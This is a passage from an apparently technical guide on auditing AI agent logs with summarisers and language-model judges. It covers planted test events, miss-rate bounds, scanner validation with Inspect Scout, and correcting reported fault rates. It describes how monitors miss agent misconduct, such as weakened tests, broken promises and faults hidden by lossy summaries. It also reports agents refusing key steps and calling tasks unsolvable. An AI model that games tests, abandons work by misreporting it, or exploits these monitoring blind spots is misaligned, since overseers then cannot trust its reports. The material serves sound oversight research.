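Zhao and colleagues also built their own memory system, AMA-Agent. Its compression prompt instructs a model to pick out key turns, such as those where something changed, an important error occurred or the agent moved to a new subgoal. The model must also copy commands, code, identifiers, numbers and error messages word for word. This is close to the copying rule for step records, but it omits promises, claims and permissions. A summary of the tolerance run made with this prompt should preserve the edit exactly but could lose the promise.

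If the records AMA-Agent retrieves don't answer the question, it can also return to the log to fetch neighbouring turns or write code to search the whole run. Its instructions require code for questions that involve counting, because a count based on a few retrieved turns would be too low.

The table shows how many questions Qwen3-32B answered correctly with different kinds of access.

| What the model could use | Correct answers |
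|---|---|
| One summary, rewritten after each chunk (Mem1) | 12.3% |
| One summary, rewritten after each chunk (MemAgent) | 27.7% |
| A summary of each chunk and one of the whole run (MemoryBank) | 34.0% |
| A compressed overview that guides a search of the original text (MemoRAG) | 46.1% |
| The log itself, with the middle removed if it was too long | 51.8% |
| AMA-Agent's records, with searches of the log | 57.2% |

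AMA-Agent's score reflects its extra search tools as well as its compression. Without those tools, the score fell to 44%. However, that version received only the few records most similar to each question, and a judge could read them all. The model's marking of the answers matched human marking on 92.7% of a sample of 300, so marking errors are unlikely to explain the larger gaps.

A smaller experiment measured the loss from compression alone. In a grid game called BabyAI, the model answered 46% of questions correctly when given the exact turns that contained the evidence, and between 27% and 37% when given compressed versions of those turns from four memory systems. The systems had therefore lost details while writing the records, before any search took place.

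These results probably understate what a summariser designed for agent logs can do. Many of the systems were built for conversations. One of them, Mem0, extracted four facts from a man's short description of himself, but none from 15 turns of an agent's run. Qwen3-32B is also a fairly weak model, and GPT-5.2 answered 72% of the questions when it read the logs directly.

An evaluator can borrow the BabyAI design. If a model can't answer a question from the summary, the evaluator can ask it again with the original passage. If the model then succeeds, the summary has lost information needed for the answer. If it fails again, the problem is probably the question or the model.

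### Planted events

Evaluators can use questions to test whether a summary keeps ordinary details, but misconduct may be too rare for them to have many real examples. They can plant events in the logs to create known examples. Wang and colleagues used the same idea for compaction, inserting user instructions into logs.

The evaluator plants the fault from the tolerance run by adding a promise and an edit to a copy of another log. Any later view of the file must show the new value, or the log will contradict itself. In half the copies, the agent should restore the tolerance, so that the test also measures false alarms. The wording and position of the planted events should vary, and some should fall near a cut between chunks. The evaluator then runs the whole process and checks the step records, chunk summaries and verdict to find where any event disappeared.

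Suppose the summaries keep all 60 planted events. The miss rate could still be well above zero. If each event has the same independent chance m of going missing, the chance of no misses in 60 is (1 − m)^60. Setting this to 5% gives the highest miss rate that the result doesn't rule out at 95% confidence:

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

If the summaries miss none of 60 test events, the true miss rate could still be almost 5%, at 95% confidence. With no misses, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of events, so showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 events without a miss. A single miss in 60 raises the limit to about 7.7%.

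The calculation assumes that the events are independent, so it is better to spread the sixty events over many logs. If they were all in one log, one bad chunk summary could lose several of them. The limit also applies only to events like the planted ones. If every planted promise contains the words "for now", the test reveals little about promises that agents phrase differently.

### Verdicts from the log and from the summary

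The last test shows whether the details lost in summarising change the judge's verdict. The judge reads each log in one call and its summary in another, using the same criteria. People should label the runs too, because the verdict from the full log can also be wrong. The medical video study in the previous section made this kind of comparison.

The judge should read each full log twice, to measure how often its verdict changes without a summary. Suppose the verdict changes on 4 of 100 logs between the two readings, and on 12 when the judge reads the summary instead of the full log. Only the extra 8 changes are evidence against the summaries. If 10 of the 12 went from fail on the full log to pass on the summary, the summaries are probably obscuring faults.

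Testing on short logs makes the summaries look better than they are, since there is less to leave out and there are fewer handovers between chunks. An evaluator can make the test harder by cutting a 60,000-token log into twelve chunks of 5,000 tokens, which gives the same number of handovers as the twelve-chunk tolerance run. However, small chunks are still easier to read than large ones.

### Repeated agreement does not show correctness

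Running a judge several times is much cheaper than any of these tests. Dubois and colleagues recommend it as a consistency check, since conflicting results point to an unreliable judge or an unclear prompt. But a judge can be consistently wrong, so the five matching labels that Transect's model gave most outputs don't show that those labels were correct.

If a summary leaves out an event, five readings of that summary will all miss it. If each reading instead had an independent 20% chance of missing the event, all five would miss it only 0.03% of the time. Writing five new summaries may not help either, because a summariser whose prompt doesn't mention promises may leave the promise at step 141 out of all five.

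A second model may miss the same things as the first, so it is safer to add a method that works differently, such as a text search or a comparison of the files before and after the run. Dubois and colleagues suggest running several methods side by side and having a person review the cases where they disagree.

### Inspect Scout: checking a scanner against human labels

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) developed Inspect Scout with Meridian Labs. UK AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* divides the work into seven stages: define the question, organise the logs, read some of them, refine the question, design a scanner, validate it and use the results. A scanner is any automated check for a pattern in a log, such as a text search or a language-model judge.

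Dubois and colleagues demonstrate the stages on logs from security challenges where a model had scored surprisingly badly. They read some of the logs and found that the agent had sometimes refused to do key steps. A search for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry" found a few refusals but missed others with different wording, so they used a language model to sort the runs into four categories, from no refusal to a persistent refusal to attempt the task.

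To validate a scanner, they recommend the following procedure:

1. Run the scanner and choose a sample that covers every category, both passed and failed runs, and uncertain cases.
2. Include runs that the scanner didn't flag, since these are the only place to find what it missed.
3. Have people label the sample, ideally without seeing the scanner's results or knowing what the researcher expects. One careful person is enough for an objective question, but a subjective one needs several.
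4. Compare the two sets of labels.

If a category is too rare to sample, they suggest collecting more data or using synthetic cases, and planted events could serve this purpose.

In the refusal example, a researcher labelled 400 runs. The scanner had an F1 score of 0.998 for whether a refusal occurred, and 99.0% of its labels across the four categories were correct. The paper names GPT-5 as the scanner but attributes these scores to Claude Sonnet 4, so it is unclear which model they belong to. Refusals are fairly easy to recognise, but a broken promise spread over 100 steps would be much harder.

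After looking at the results, Dubois and colleagues widened one definition to include agents that abandon a task by calling it unsolvable, and ran the scanner again on the same sample. This is a sensible way to improve a scanner, but a score from the second run would overstate how well the scanner works, because the sample had already influenced the definition. An evaluator should set aside some labelled runs for a final test.

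Meridian Labs' *Workflow* explains that Inspect Scout reports balanced accuracy, the average of the share of true cases a scanner catches and the share of clean cases it passes. This measure works well for rare faults. If 4% of runs contain a fault, a scanner that never flags anything has a raw accuracy of 96% but a balanced accuracy of 50%. However, Meridian Labs' *Validation* says that when a scanner returns several results for one log, a single matching result counts as a pass. A log with three planted events could therefore pass after the scanner found only one, so the evaluator should count the events separately.

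### Weighting the sample

Choosing extra runs from some categories makes rare cases easier to study, but it distorts the error rates unless the evaluator corrects for it. Suppose 40 of 1,000 runs contain a weakened test that the agent left in place. The judge flags 35 runs, 25 of them correctly. The 15 cases it missed are among the 965 runs it didn't flag.

People check all 35 flagged runs and a random one in five of the others (193 runs), where they would expect to find three missed cases. Each missed case in the sample represents about five among all the unflagged runs, so the judge caught about 25 of 40 cases, or 63%. Counting each missed case only once would give 25 of 28, or 89%, which is too high.

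*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) applies the same statistics to content moderation. It recommends, more generally, estimating error rates on a sample drawn in the same way as the main data, with the same weights.

Three missed cases are also too few for a precise estimate. The full set could contain anywhere from about 4 to 40 missed cases, so the judge may have caught between 38% and 86% of the real cases.

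### Correcting the rate for misses and false alarms

An evaluator with many runs often wants to know how common a fault is, or which of two agents commits it less. The rate that the judge reports depends on its errors:

q = p·s + (1 − p)·f

Here q is the share of runs the judge flags, p is the share that actually have the fault, s is the share of faulty runs it flags, and f is the share of clean runs it flags.

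Poor summaries lower s. Suppose the summaries of agent A's logs keep the evidence in 90% of true cases, and the judge catches 70% of the cases where it has the evidence. Then s is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. Agent B's logs are harder to summarise, and the summaries keep the evidence in only 57% of cases, so s is about 0.40. Both agents commit the fault in 4% of runs, and f is 1% for both.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
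|---|---|---|
| True rate, p | 4% | 4% |
| Share of cases caught, s | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| Real cases flagged, p·s | 2.52% | 1.60% |
| False alarms, (1 − p)·f | 0.96% | 0.96% |
| Reported rate, q | 3.48% | 2.56% |

Agent B looks safer only because its logs summarise badly. Solving the equation for p gives the correction:

p = (q − f) / (s − f)

The corrected rate is (0.0348 − 0.01) / (0.63 − 0.01) = 0.04 for agent A and (0.0256 − 0.01) / (0.40 − 0.01) = 0.04 for agent B. The correction works only if the evaluator measures s separately for each agent. Using agent A's value for both would give agent B a corrected rate of 0.025, so agent B would still look safer.

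Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this correction and show how to calculate its uncertainty. In the notation used here, the standard error is approximately:

√[q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)²·f(1 − f)/m₀ + p²·s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s − f)

The judge reads n runs, and the evaluator estimates f from m₀ runs known to be clean and s from m₁ runs known to contain the fault. With 1,000 runs, 200 clean ones and 60 with planted faults, the 95% interval for agent A is 4% plus or minus 2.9 percentage points. For agent B it is plus or minus 4.4 points, which includes zero. (Lee and colleagues add small adjustments for limited samples, which matter here because an f of 1% would rest on only two false alarms.)

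False alarms account for more than half of the variance for both agents. When there are few flags, people can remove this source of variance by checking them all. At a little over 20 minutes per verdict, as in the tolerance run, checking 35 flagged runs would take about 12 hours. If 25 are real, the confirmed rate is 2.5%, and dividing by 0.63 gives the same estimate of 4%, now plus or minus 1.7 points. The evaluator no longer needs f, but still has to assume that the judge catches real faults as often as planted ones.

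### When the correction is unreliable

The formula divides by s − f, which magnifies every error in the other numbers when the judge barely separates faulty runs from clean ones. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), language models judged two small models' answers to biology questions. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but with Mistral Large as the judge, the raw scores put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, and the 95% interval was entirely on the wrong side of zero.

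The judge was much worse at assessing Gemma's answers than Qwen's, with an s − f of 0.09 compared with 0.38. Measuring the error rates separately removed most of the bias, but the interval ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. The PPI++ method starts from the human labels and uses the judge's scores only to adjust them. It correctly put Gemma ahead, but by about 15 points. Fiedler concludes that evaluators should weaken their claims when the judge is this poor, which seems better than picking the method with the most convenient answer.

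The correction also works poorly for very rare faults. If 0.1% of runs contain a fault and the judge wrongly flags 0.1% of the clean ones, about half of its flags are false even if it catches 90% of real cases. If q is smaller than the estimate of f, the formula gives a negative rate, which usually means the sample is too small or the estimate of f is wrong.

A reported fault rate near zero can be the most misleading result. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a judge that evaluated transaction agents. The judge caught only about a fifth of known defect patterns, and in one case flagged nothing. The paper argues that without independent human data, a reported rate of 0% puts no limit on how high the true rate could be. If the summaries always omit a certain kind of fault, the judge will report almost no faults of that kind, however common they are.

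The same paper warns against mixing units. Its estimate of s was for patterns of defects, but the reported rate was for single turns, so the paper presents its corrected figures only as rough illustrations. For agent runs, s should be the share of faulty runs that end in a fail verdict for that fault, not the share of planted sentences that survive summarising.

### What to keep and report

Other people can check a verdict only if the evaluator keeps the material behind it:

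- the raw log, including any compaction summaries the agent received and the files from the start and end of the run
- the step records and every intermediate summary
- the full prompts and criteria for the summariser and the judge
- the exact version and settings of each model
- the chunk settings, including size limits, overlap and what passes from one chunk to the next

Inspect Scout stores some of this automatically, including the location of the source log, the scanner's version and parameters, the messages it cited and the results of any validation. The evaluator should also record the tool's settings for compaction and for splitting logs. Model versions matter because, as Dubois and colleagues point out, a new model may respond differently to the same prompt, and the evaluator then has to validate the whole setup again.

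Published results should include the raw and corrected rates, s and f with their intervals, and the number of labelled runs behind them. Fiedler adds that a comparison of two models should state whether the models share error rates and justify this if they do. The evaluator should also report what share of the verdicts people checked against the source, how they chose those verdicts and how many they overturned.

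For the 1,000 runs above, the report could read: "The judge flagged 35 runs. We checked all 35 against the logs and confirmed 25. We also checked a random 193 of the 965 unflagged runs and found the fault in three of them. In total, we checked 22.8% of the verdicts and overturned 13. We estimate that 4% of runs contained the fault, with a 95% interval of about 2.9% to 6.5%."
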